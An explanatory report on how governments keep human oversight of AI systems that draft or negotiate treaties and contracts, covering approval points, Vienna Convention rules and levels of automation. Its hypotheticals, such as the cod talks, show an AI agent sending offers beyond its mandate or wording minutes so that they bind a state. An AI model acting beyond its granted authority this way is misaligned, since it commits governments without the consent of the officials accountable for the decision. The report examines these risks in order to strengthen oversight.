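# Human Oversight and Override of AI Systems That Negotiate or Draft Agreements for Governments

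## How agreements are made and what AI already does in the process

Government officials negotiate an agreement by stating what they want and trading concessions, then write down the result and ask someone with authority to accept it. "Agreement" here covers treaties, which bind states under international law; non-binding arrangements, such as many memoranda of understanding; and public contracts, through which a government buys goods or services. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, foreign ministries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, mostly reading, summarising and drafting. Human oversight means the arrangements by which officials keep the power to stop an AI system, correct what it writes or refuse what it proposes. An override is a human decision to do any of these things.

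### From mandate to ratification

Before two neighbouring states negotiate how much cod each may catch in shared waters, each government gives its delegation a mandate, which sets out what the negotiators may seek, offer and accept. One delegation might be allowed to let the neighbour catch up to 10,000 tonnes a year. That ceiling is its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept before walking away. Ministers hold the first veto, since they can narrow the mandate or decline to open talks. Some governments have a formal approval step. The Council of the European Union must authorise the opening of treaty talks, and American officials need clearance under a State Department procedure known as Circular 175.

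The delegation then writes an opening position, say 6,000 tonnes, which is usually less generous than the mandate allows. Until someone sends it, the head of delegation, the ministry's lawyers or the finance department can change any figure in it with almost no consequences, because the other side has not seen it.

That protection ends once the two sides exchange offers. Negotiators commonly make each concession conditional on the whole package, so an offer of 8,000 tonnes is not yet a promise. But the neighbour now knows that the government was willing to consider 8,000. Either side can still refuse, and the government at home can order its delegation to take a harder position or leave the talks.

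As positions converge, negotiators turn them into draft text. In multilateral talks they put square brackets around disputed wording, and a delegation can hold up the text by refusing to remove a bracket. Small differences in wording matter. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández gives a diplomat's examples: "took note of" is neutral, "welcomed" implies endorsement, and "condemned" is the strongest rebuke.

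Lawyers next check the draft for inconsistencies, translation errors and unintended obligations. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate talks, American lawyers found "shall" in a clause on developed countries' emission targets where they had expected "should". A binding "shall" might have forced President Obama to seek the Senate's approval, which he was unlikely to get. The conference secretariat corrected the word before delegates adopted the agreement.

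In many two-party negotiations, the chief negotiators then initial the text. Initialling confirms that this is the text they negotiated, but it doesn't normally bind either party. A government can still stop at this stage, though doing so can have serious political consequences. Ukraine and the EU initialled an association agreement in March 2012. In November 2013, a week before the planned signing, the Ukrainian government suspended its preparations. Mass protests followed, and the president lost power three months later.

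To sign a treaty, a person normally needs "full powers", a document naming them as the state's representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need this document. If a government wants to review the text again, its representative can sign ad referendum, which makes the signature subject to the government's later confirmation. Some agreements bind the state once signed. Others must also be ratified, which means the state confirms internationally that it consents to be bound, and in many countries parliament votes first. For example, President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999.

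Fewer people review agreements other than treaties. A non-binding arrangement usually needs no vote in parliament, and a contract may need only the approval of an official with authority to spend the money. A mistake in a procurement contract is therefore less likely to be caught by someone who can block it. More people review a treaty late in the process, but a parliament can usually only accept or reject the text and can seldom change a clause.

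### Four kinds of override

Suppose an AI system helping with the cod talks writes an offer of 12,000 tonnes, 2,000 more than the mandate allows. An official's options depend on how far the offer has progressed.

If the offer is still a draft, the official can change 12,000 to 10,000 or tell the system to start again. This is the easiest override, and it is available at every stage where the official receives the text before it goes out, but it works only if the official notices the figure.

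Stopping the system means halting it mid-task, so that it sends no more messages and edits no more files. If it has already sent the mistaken offer of 12,000 tonnes, stopping it prevents further mistakes, but the neighbour still has the offer.

To withdraw the offer, the government has to tell the neighbour that it no longer stands, so the success of this override depends partly on the other side. The neighbour may already have accepted, or may argue that it relied on the figure, and the legal consequences depend on the stage the talks had reached. Even if the withdrawal succeeds, the neighbour will reasonably suspect that 12,000 was once acceptable to somebody.

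Rejecting a text means refusing a draft as a whole, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The chief negotiator can do this before initialling, a minister before signature, and a parliament before ratification. This override remains available the longest. It can also stop errors that no one can trace to a single offer, such as two clauses that are damaging only in combination. The drawback is that it discards the good clauses along with the bad ones.

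An office can have one of these powers and lack another. A ministry with a reliable off switch but no agreed way to retract an offer could shut down its system within seconds, then take a week to decide who should contact the neighbouring government.

### Chatbots, agents and where the human stands

An AI agent takes several steps towards a goal, such as sending messages or editing files, without a person dictating each step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* uses a similar working definition, describing agents as systems that take instructions in ordinary language and then autonomously pursue difficult goals in complex environments. Kelly Fletcher, the US State Department's chief information officer, gave an everyday example in September 2025, in Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic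 AI to assist employee tasks*. She wanted a tool that would tell her how much leave she had and then file the leave request in a different computer system.

In the cod talks, whether the delegation uses a chatbot or an agent determines which overrides remain. A chatbot can write the 12,000-tonne offer, but a person has to copy it into an email and press send, and may see the figure while doing so. An agent with access to the delegation's email account can send the offer itself, so somebody has to build in any pause before sending.

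Agents nonetheless appeal to diplomats, who are short of time. Pérez-Hernández imagines agents that follow six committees at once, identify which delegations changed their language overnight and draft the analysis due in the capital by morning. Other agents, trained on past statements and voting records, would play the other delegations so that a diplomat could test a phrase before proposing it. He estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents could do work that used to need fifteen. He has built virtual embassies as personal experiments, but he reports no measurements from a working delegation. He leaves political judgment, personal trust and accountability to the diplomat, and he wants governments to begin with low-stakes pilots.

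A human in the loop approves each action before the AI system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. Officials disagree about which approach to use. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a Washington conference in October 2026 that his agency no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop. He would let agents do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a sound framework for managing risk. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop, saying that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

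Both men were talking about government computing, and their disagreement applies only in part to diplomacy. Rojas's argument is strongest where there are many small actions, because approving each one would use up the time saved. A delegation makes few offers, and each is important enough for a person to read before it is sent. Watching from outside the loop also assumes that the watcher can step in before the harm is done, which is unlikely once another government has opened the message. However, if both sides let agents trade offers at machine speed, there would again be too many actions for the available staff to approve one by one.

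### What governments do now, and what they plan

The US State Department's use of AI has the fullest public record. *The Future of Diplomacy* (Guru, 2025) recounts that the US embassy in Guinea began using ChatGPT in late 2022 to condense daily media reports and to write speeches and press guidance. The department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in late 2024. Staff use it to translate and summarise text and to search the department's manual. Help with drafting cables, the formal reports that diplomats send home, was a large part of the case for it. Staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). The TMF, a federal fund, put $18.2 million into the department's AI tools.

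TMF reports that StateChat has reached 62,000 of the department's 80,000 employees, and that users say it saves them an average of two hours a week. That average cannot hold across all 62,000, because they would then save about 6 million hours a year, and TMF projects nearly 2 million for 2026. The figures do show that use is routine and widespread. They don't cover negotiation, which none of the department's public accounts of StateChat lists among its uses.

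Secrecy rules may explain part of that silence. StateChat handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). Governments normally classify the core of a negotiating position, especially the reservation value. An official following the rules could therefore ask StateChat for background on the cod trade but could not give it the 10,000-tonne ceiling.

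StateChat also shows that an outside decision can change a tool officials already use. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the department moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that the chatbot's data went back to what was available in May 2024. An official preparing for talks in March 2026 would have had to supply nearly two years of events by hand, or at least notice that they were missing.

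Through the spring of 2026, the department had plans for AI agents but had not deployed any. Fletcher announced early in the year that "we're going to roll out agentic AI", but the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses explicitly listed no agentic tools, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. In April Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was "at an exploration stage". Her leading candidate for an agent was the paperwork for moving thousands of diplomats, with their children and pets, every two or three years. In FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), she said that agents might stress-test a policy, but people would make the foreign policy decisions. She also said that employees would be responsible for what their agents did, and that the department wanted to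 be able to monitor what an agent decided and why.

The American project closest to negotiation is a teaching aid, ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) built the bot to suggest negotiation strategies and anticipate responses, drawing on its oral history interviews with diplomats and the State Department's published historical documents. The project came out of a State Department initiative and is still in testing.

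Russian negotiator Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, has gone further in describing how AI can help with the text of an agreement. He told journalists on 27 November 2026 that AI "certainly" helps in preparing for negotiations, the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He said a user can load data into a model and ask what an agreement, for example a diplomatic one, would look like, then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. Dmitriev added that people should not rely on the model alone and must always check its output, and that the human role is extremely important.

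In the remarks ПРАЙМ reported, Dmitriev spoke of what one "can" ask AI and named no negotiation in which he had done so. *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, presented the same remarks as an admission that he uses AI on drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. That may be true, but the general wording in ПРАЙМ does not establish it. It is also unclear which model he meant. He praised Russian models, but АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) noted that he had recently described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American model. The choice of model matters for secrecy because asking how to strengthen Russia's position reveals something about that position to whoever runs the model.

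As Dmitriev describes it, the human can still fully exercise two of the four overrides, correcting the draft and rejecting it. There is no offer to withdraw because nothing has gone to the other side. But his second question makes checking harder, because a model that rewrites a text to favour one party also produces the arguments for the new version. The official has to judge whether the other side would find those arguments as persuasive as they look on the screen.

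In reply to a freedom-of-information request in November 2025, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2025) said it did not allow staff to use AI with classified information. It had no formally approved AI tool because it did not yet have the documents it needed to assess one. Staff could use online AI sites with unclassified material if they followed the ministry's guide and avoided blacklisted sites, and the ministry preferred Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The requester had not asked about negotiation, and the reply does not mention it. As at the State Department, the ban on classified material would keep AI away from most of a negotiating mandate, even if the ministry had no objection to using AI in negotiation.

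On 19 January 2026 the United Arab Emirates' Ministry of Foreign Trade signed a contract with Presight, an Abu Dhabi company, for a platform to analyse data from ports, shipping routes, customs records and trade deals. Aletihad's *Ministry of Foreign Trade partners with Presight* (2026), which reproduces the state news agency's text, lists support for "negotiating advantageous trade deals" among the stated benefits. That could mean anything from better import statistics to proposed concessions. The National's *UAE to launch AI-driven foreign trade platform in boost to global impact* describes what the platform would do "once in operation", and no report that it is running had surfaced by early December 2026.

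The same government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, to support decisions and analyse them in real time, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. In many countries the cabinet approves negotiating mandates, so an AI adviser to the cabinet could influence an agreement before negotiators start drafting it.

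Think tanks and trade bodies have also built tools for negotiators, and accounts of government use sometimes include them. The best known is a simulator for a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that a user assembles a draft from 20 possible provisions on territory, security, economics and justice. For each provision, the simulator has scores from 0 to 10 for how far it satisfies Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and for how willing each party is to bargain over it. A chart shows whether the whole draft keeps each party above the level below which it would probably abandon the talks. If a party falls below that level, the simulator can highlight provisions that might bring it back.

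According to CSIS, the user drafts the agreement, and AI helped the researchers earlier, when they extracted the 20 provisions from published peace proposals. Guru instead describes the AI as drafting the agreement. The scores come from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. The minimums work like reservation values, but they are outsiders' estimates of numbers that governments keep secret. A draft that satisfies all four parties on the chart therefore meets only the experts' estimates of what those parties would accept. CSIS does not report that any delegation has used the simulator in talks. The International Chamber of Commerce and IBM built a narrower tool, the Cognitive Trade Advisor, which Guru says answers questions about existing trade agreements so that delegates spend less time preparing.

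By early December 2026, no public case had surfaced of a state letting software negotiate or conclude a treaty alone. A treaty concluded by software would be hard to hide, since treaties carry the names of the people who signed them and the United Nations Charter requires member states to register them. It would be much easier to hide that software had done the bargaining if a minister signed the result. Help with preparation leaves the least public evidence because governments keep their mandates and early drafts secret, so the public record probably understates how much of that work AI already does.

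## When an AI's offer or draft can bind a state

Under treaty law, only people can sign a treaty for a government, and most treaties require several human acts before they bind anyone. But a state can also commit itself without signing a treaty. International courts have held governments to a minister's spoken reply, to public statements and to the minutes of a meeting. An AI system that writes to another government, or drafts what a minister will say or sign, could therefore help create a commitment earlier than officials expect.

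### Who can act for a state

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers written agreements between states. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that states follow because they regard it as binding.

Article 2(1)(c) defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons to represent the State". Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need this document, and neither does anyone else if the states concerned evidently intended to do without it. Without full powers, an ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country, and a delegate accredited to a conference can adopt a treaty text there, but neither office alone gives its holder the power to consent to the treaty.

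The drafters had humans in mind when they wrote "person". A government that named an AI agent in its full powers would be relying on a reading that no court has accepted, and the other side could refuse the document. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that legal personality would be superfluous and perhaps counterproductive for agents that obey treaties, but it does not address agents that negotiate them.

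If someone acts for a state in making a treaty without authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it (Article 8). The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, gave an example in its 1966 commentary. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, apparently with authority from only one of them. The mistake did no harm because that convention still needed ratification, which followed. The Commission also accepted that a state can confirm an unauthorised act through its conduct, for instance by relying on the treaty.

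Suppose the cod delegation's AI agent emails the neighbouring government to accept a text with a figure of 12,000 tonnes. No international court has ruled on a message that software sent by itself, so any answer is inference. One view is that nobody with authority acted, so the message has no effect unless the delegation's own government confirms it. The other is that the agent was a tool, like a fax machine, and the message is the act of the official whose account it came from. If the account belongs to a junior official, the result is the same under both views, because that official had no authority either. If it belongs to the foreign minister, the second view is dangerous for the delegation's state, because the neighbour can argue that the acceptance came from someone who needs no full powers.

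Even then, a stray email would rarely amount to a treaty. Under Article 13, an exchange of documents expresses consent only if the documents provide that it will or the states had otherwise agreed that it would. The greater risk is that the government finds the message, keeps negotiating as though it were valid, and so appears to confirm it.

### From initials to ratification

Under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's text becomes "authentic and definitive" when the negotiators sign it, sign it ad referendum or initial it, unless they have agreed on another procedure. If an AI system has put a damaging clause into the draft and nobody has noticed by then, the clause becomes part of the settled text. A government that has only initialled the text can still refuse to sign it, but can no longer change it without the other negotiating states' agreement.

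Initials can also bind a state, because Article 12 treats initialling as signature where the negotiating states agreed that it would. A delegation therefore needs to settle that point before anyone initials the text. Signing ad referendum is safer for a negotiator who has had one night to read a long draft that software helped to write.

Article 14 requires ratification only when the treaty provides for it, the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, the representative signed subject to ratification, or the state's intention to sign on that basis appears from the full powers or the negotiations. If none of these applies and the treaty takes effect on signature, the minister who signs is the last person who can reject the text. Officials may be counting on parliament to catch errors later, but that review will not take place unless national law requires it.

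Articles 11 and 14 largely let the parties choose how to consent, and Article 11 allows any means they agree on. Two governments could therefore agree in advance that matching messages from their systems would, for example, adjust a cod quota each month within fixed limits. This too is inference, but nothing in the Convention appears to forbid it. Ministers would then make the human decision at the start, when they approved the limits, and no one would necessarily look at individual adjustments.

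Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did so in May 2002, when it notified the UN that it did not intend to join the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. A government that discovers a drafting error between signature and ratification can still decline to ratify, but in the meantime it is not entirely free to act as if it had never signed.

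### Limits the other side does not know about

The Convention makes it difficult for a government to escape a bad agreement by showing that its negotiator, or its software, broke domestic rules. Under Article 46, a state can rely on a breach of its own law about who may conclude treaties only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. In 2002, in a boundary case that Cameroon brought against Nigeria, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected Nigeria's argument that a declaration was not binding because its head of state had signed it without the approval Nigeria's constitution required. The court held that states have no general duty to follow legal and constitutional developments in other countries.

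Article 47 covers narrower limits, such as an instruction to one negotiator about one treaty. If the negotiator ignores the instruction, the state cannot use this to invalidate its consent unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before the negotiator gave consent, because otherwise they could not have known about it. In the cod talks, the delegation's 10,000-tonne ceiling is secret, so if an authorised minister signs a text that allows 12,000 tonnes, the neighbour can hold the government to that figure. This applies whether the ceiling was in the minister's brief or in the instructions to the AI system that prepared the text.

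The government can solve this by disclosing who has authority while keeping the numbers to itself, because a neighbour that knew the ceiling would at once ask for all of it. Before talks open, the government could tell the neighbour in writing that only the head of delegation may make offers, that no message generated by software expresses consent, and that any text remains subject to confirmation by the minister. Under Article 78, a notification counts as made only once the other state or the treaty's depositary receives it, so the delegation should get an acknowledgement.

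The lack of such disclosure caused Britain trouble in 1809. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and its Orders in Council, which restricted neutral trade with France and its allies, had damaged relations with the United States. Foreign secretary George Canning told David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, that Britain would withdraw the orders for American ships on three conditions. The Americans had to reopen trade with Britain while keeping it closed to France, give up wartime trade with enemy colonies that had been closed to them in peacetime, and accept that the Royal Navy could seize American ships that broke the ban on trade with France.

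Canning allowed Erskine to show the Americans the whole dispatch. Erskine discussed its contents with them but did not hand it over, and when they resisted the conditions, he made the agreement without those conditions. In April he exchanged notes with Secretary of State Robert Smith, promising that the orders would lapse on 10 June. President Madison announced that trade would reopen on that date, and hundreds of American ships put to sea.

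Canning disowned the agreement as soon as he heard of it in May and recalled Erskine. Britain let ships that had sailed in reliance on the agreement finish their voyages, partly admitting that others should not suffer for its envoy's mistake. Madison restored the trade ban in August. Erskine's replacement, Francis James Jackson, then insinuated that the Americans had known all along that Erskine was exceeding his instructions. The administration denied it and in November refused to deal with Jackson any further. The two countries went to war in 1812, partly over the same orders, though the failed agreement was only one of the events that led to it.

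When Britain disowned the agreement its envoy David Erskine made with the United States in 1809, it avoided being bound but lost the envoy, the settlement and much of its credibility in Washington. Under the modern Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Erskine's office alone would not have let him consent to a treaty, so Britain could probably still have disowned the agreement under Article 8. If he had carried full powers, Article 47 would have prevented this unless he had shown the Americans the dispatch limiting his authority. The quarrel over what the Americans knew of his instructions would be harder to settle with an AI negotiator, whose instructions might run to many pages and change daily.

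Under Article 48, a state can invoke error only if the mistake concerned a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was essential to its consent. A false estimate of the cod stock might qualify, but a poor bargain or a figure above the mandate does not. A state also cannot invoke error if it contributed to the error by its own conduct or if the circumstances should have alerted it. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), the ICJ rejected Thailand's claim that it had accepted a boundary map by mistake, noting that the Siamese officials who saw the map were in a position to judge it. By the same reasoning, a government that relied on an AI system's stock estimate without checking it would struggle to show that it had not contributed to the error.

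Article 79 governs mistakes in wording. The signatory and contracting states can correct a text if they agree that it contains an error, and the corrected text then normally replaces the faulty one from the beginning. If the treaty has a depositary, the depositary proposes the correction and sets a time limit for objections, and a single objection prevents automatic correction. The procedure works well for errors that every state wants fixed, such as a misplaced decimal point, but badly when another state wants to keep a clause that an AI system inserted.

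### Three ways to be bound without a treaty signature

Three cases show that something other than a signed formal treaty can bind a state, although in each case the words came from senior people.

In July 1919 the Danish minister to Norway told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen and that Denmark was confident Norway would make no difficulties over Danish sovereignty in Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". Norway later declined to confirm this in writing, and in 1931 it proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland. In a 1933 judgment reproduced in the case-law database WorldCourts, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that Ihlen's reply was binding because a foreign minister gave it for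 his government, in answer to a foreign diplomat's request, on a matter within his responsibilities. Norway objected that it had not foreseen Denmark extending its trade monopoly to the whole island, but the judges replied that it could have foreseen this.

A language model can easily produce a courteous sentence like Ihlen's. If software sent such a reply from a foreign minister's office today, the other state could argue that the reply met all the conditions the court listed. The minister's government could answer that no minister had said anything, whereas Ihlen had spoken himself and kept a note of what he said. That answer seems stronger, but the government would have to prove it with logs that it might not want to show. It would also lose this defence if the minister had glanced at the draft and approved it.

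In the second case, a state was bound by statements that no foreign diplomat had requested. Australia sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and during 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that the coming series would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice found that these statements bound France and that the dispute therefore no longer had an object. Such a statement, oral or written, binds a state if the state intended to be bound. Nobody has to accept the promise or give anything in return.

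Judges infer a state's intention to be bound from the words of a statement and its circumstances, so a government might not escape an AI-written promise by saying that no one intended it. A statement that stayed on a president's website for weeks would look deliberate. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) limit this risk by treating a declaration as binding only if it is clear and specific and comes from an authority with the power to make it. Any doubt about its scope favours a restrictive reading. A statement by a chatbot on a fisheries ministry's public website would probably not meet these conditions, but an AI-written communiqué issued in the prime minister's name might.

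Meeting records pose a more ordinary risk, because ministries already use AI to summarise meetings. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of talks in Doha about a long dispute over islands and sea boundaries. The minutes recorded what the parties had "agreed", including that they might take the matter to the ICJ after May 1991. Qatar did so. Bahrain's minister said he had never thought he was signing a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have allowed him to sign one that took effect at once.

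In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice ruled against Bahrain by 15 votes to 1. The judges found it unnecessary to ask what either country's foreign minister had intended. They held that the minutes were an international agreement because they set out commitments to which the parties had consented, rather than just describing a discussion and listing points of agreement and disagreement. Qatar's six-month delay in trying to register the minutes with the UN did not change this.

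An AI note-taker could therefore turn a discussion into an agreement through the way it words the summary. "Qatar indicated that it could accept the formula" reports a position, whereas "The parties agreed on the formula", under a heading such as "Decisions", records a commitment. Software that condenses a long meeting into a list of action points tends towards the second style. A minister who signs the list at the end of the day cannot later rely on having meant only to confirm what had been said. As a useful precaution, the agreed records of European fisheries delegations' annual consultations commonly provide that the heads of delegation will "recommend" the arrangements to their authorities, which leaves the decision to those authorities.

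Translation is another hazard. An earlier version of the Doha minutes would have let "either of the two parties" go to court. Bahrain insisted on changing this to "the two parties", which it argued required a joint application. The two governments gave the judges different English translations of the Arabic, and in 1995 a divided court held that Qatar could apply alone. Before anyone signs a machine translation, someone who reads the language of the text and knows why the negotiators chose each word needs to check it.

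A document's label also does little to keep it from binding a state. In 2017 the ICJ held that a roughly two-page memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a binding treaty.

However, the judges in the Qatar case also restated a rule that protects ordinary bargaining. If negotiations fail to produce an agreement, a court cannot take account of the proposals and admissions the parties made during them. An AI agent's mistaken offer of 12,000 tonnes would therefore probably not bind the government in later litigation if the talks broke down, although the neighbour would still remember it. An offer becomes much more dangerous once the other side accepts it or somebody writes it into a signed record.

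### Public contracts

National law governs a contract to buy patrol boats or translation services, and the other party may bear the risk that an official lacked authority to make it. US federal law is especially strict, because an official can bind the government only with actual authority, meaning authority conferred by law or by a superior. Private companies, by contrast, can often be held to a promise by an employee who only appeared to have authority.

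The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Idaho farmers asked a local agent of a government insurer whether they could insure their spring wheat, most of which they had reseeded on land where winter wheat had failed, and the agent said they could. Published regulations excluded reseeded wheat, and when drought destroyed the crop, the insurer refused to pay. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer 5–4, holding that anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect every farmer to know what was in the government's official gazette.

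Federal agencies apply this rule by appointing contracting officers in writing, with a certificate, usually called a warrant, that states the limits of their authority. Agencies choose them for their experience, training and judgment, which are criteria for human candidates. An AI agent that emailed a supplier to accept a price would therefore not, by itself, bind the United States. This is again an inference, and there are exceptions. Courts sometimes find that authority was implied in an official's duties, and an agency can later ratify an unauthorised commitment, for example after it has accepted the goods. The hardest case would be a contracting officer who let an agent use their electronic signature, because the officer has authority and the supplier cannot tell whether the officer or the agent signed.

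Under the American rule, a supplier to the US government has to find out what the official may do, even if the limits are secret, while under Article 47 a foreign state can rely on an authorised representative unless someone tells it of the restriction. A ministry that uses one AI system for both contracts and treaties therefore cannot assume that the protection it has for contracts also applies to treaties.

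Elsewhere the law is moving towards accepting contracts that no human has reviewed. In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, a template that states can adapt and enact. The published text (UNCITRAL, 2025) defines an automated system as one that can act without requiring human review, which includes AI, and it counts negotiation as part of forming a contract. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed any of the steps that formed it. Article 7 attributes the system's action to whoever uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Attribution cannot be denied merely because the result was unexpected.

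The model law does not require human oversight, but it allows other laws or a contract term to require it. It also does not change the law of agency, so enacting it would not necessarily displace a rule like the one in *Merrill*. More countries may adopt it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth template is meant to help member countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

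A Singapore case shows how such contracts can go wrong. In April 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off its normal price data. The exchange's software wrongly treated some customers as short of collateral and began closing their positions. It bought the currency ether for them from B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market rate, according to Asia Law Network. B2C2's program had made those offers automatically, using an extreme fallback price that its programmer had set for when market data ran short. No one on either side reviewed the trades before they went through. Quoine reversed them the next day, although its own terms described completed trades as irreversible.

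In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held Quoine liable by four judges to one. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. To decide whether B2C2 knew, the majority considered what the programmer knew. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that the defence would have worked if the programmer had designed the software to exploit someone else's mistake, or had noticed the mistake later and let the program keep running. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* says the relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would have seen an obvious error, and would have let the trades be undone.

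The majority's method suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, but it is much less suitable for a language model because the developer cannot have had any particular offer in mind. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule about state of mind for automated systems and left the matter to judges. They included an optional Article 8, which covers automated actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. The other party cannot rely on such an action if they knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

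If a health ministry's purchasing agent agreed to pay $90 for a mask instead of 90 cents, the outcome could depend on which rule applied. Under the Singapore majority's approach, the ministry would need evidence about what someone at the supplier knew. Article 8 would let it argue that the price was so absurd that the supplier should have realised it was a mistake, although the supplier might reply that ministries pay unusually high prices in a pandemic. Under the American rule, the ministry could first ask whether any official with authority had agreed to the price.

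### Where a human has to act first

The law already requires some human acts before an AI system's offer or draft can bind a state. Someone who has full powers, or whose office makes them unnecessary, has to sign a treaty, and where ratification applies, the government has to decide again. For a US federal contract, an official with a contracting warrant has to agree. These acts are useful checks only if the person responsible knows what the system wrote and has time to refuse.

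Officials have to add other checks themselves, because the law will not stop a message from going out. One such check is an approval point, a step that the system cannot pass until a named human agrees. The first belongs before any message to another government that contains an offer, an acceptance or a promise. The strictest controls belong on the accounts of the head of government and the foreign minister, who can bind the state without the formal authorization known as full powers. Public statements in their names need the same check, even when they are addressed to nobody in particular.

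Before anyone signs the minutes, a person who attended the meeting needs to approve them, checking for words such as "agreed" and "undertakes". The final text also needs approval before it is initialled, in every language version that will count as authentic. If two governments want their systems to adjust terms without approval each time, ministers should fix the permitted range in the original agreement and include a way to cancel an adjustment.

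Human approval of a contract should come before acceptance, and the AI system should not be able to apply the warranted officer's signature. A ministry that wants routine purchases to go through without review can set a price ceiling in the software and agree with its suppliers in advance on how either side may reverse an obvious mistake. The terms of the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, by contrast, made filled orders irreversible.

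## Deciding how much an AI system may do without approval

A government can give an AI system one of three roles in a negotiation. An adviser proposes a move, and a human decides whether to make it. A coach comments on a move that a human has already planned. A delegate makes the move itself. In the cod talks, an adviser might suggest offering the neighbour 7,000 tonnes, a coach might warn the head of delegation that her planned offer of 8,000 concedes too much too early, and a delegate would send an offer without asking her. The law requires a person mainly to sign or accept the result, so officials have to choose the system's role for almost every earlier step.

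### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how an operator could share control of a remote undersea vehicle with a computer. It described ten levels of automation, which Sheridan restated in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 gives the human a veto window, a fixed time to cancel the action before it takes effect. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human.

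For a ministry, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the responsible official is asleep or in another meeting, the system holds an offer at level 5 but sends it to the neighbouring government at level 6.

However, a single number cannot describe a whole negotiation. The 2000 article also divided work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. A fisheries delegation could let software collect data on fish stocks without supervision but require a signature before any message is sent.

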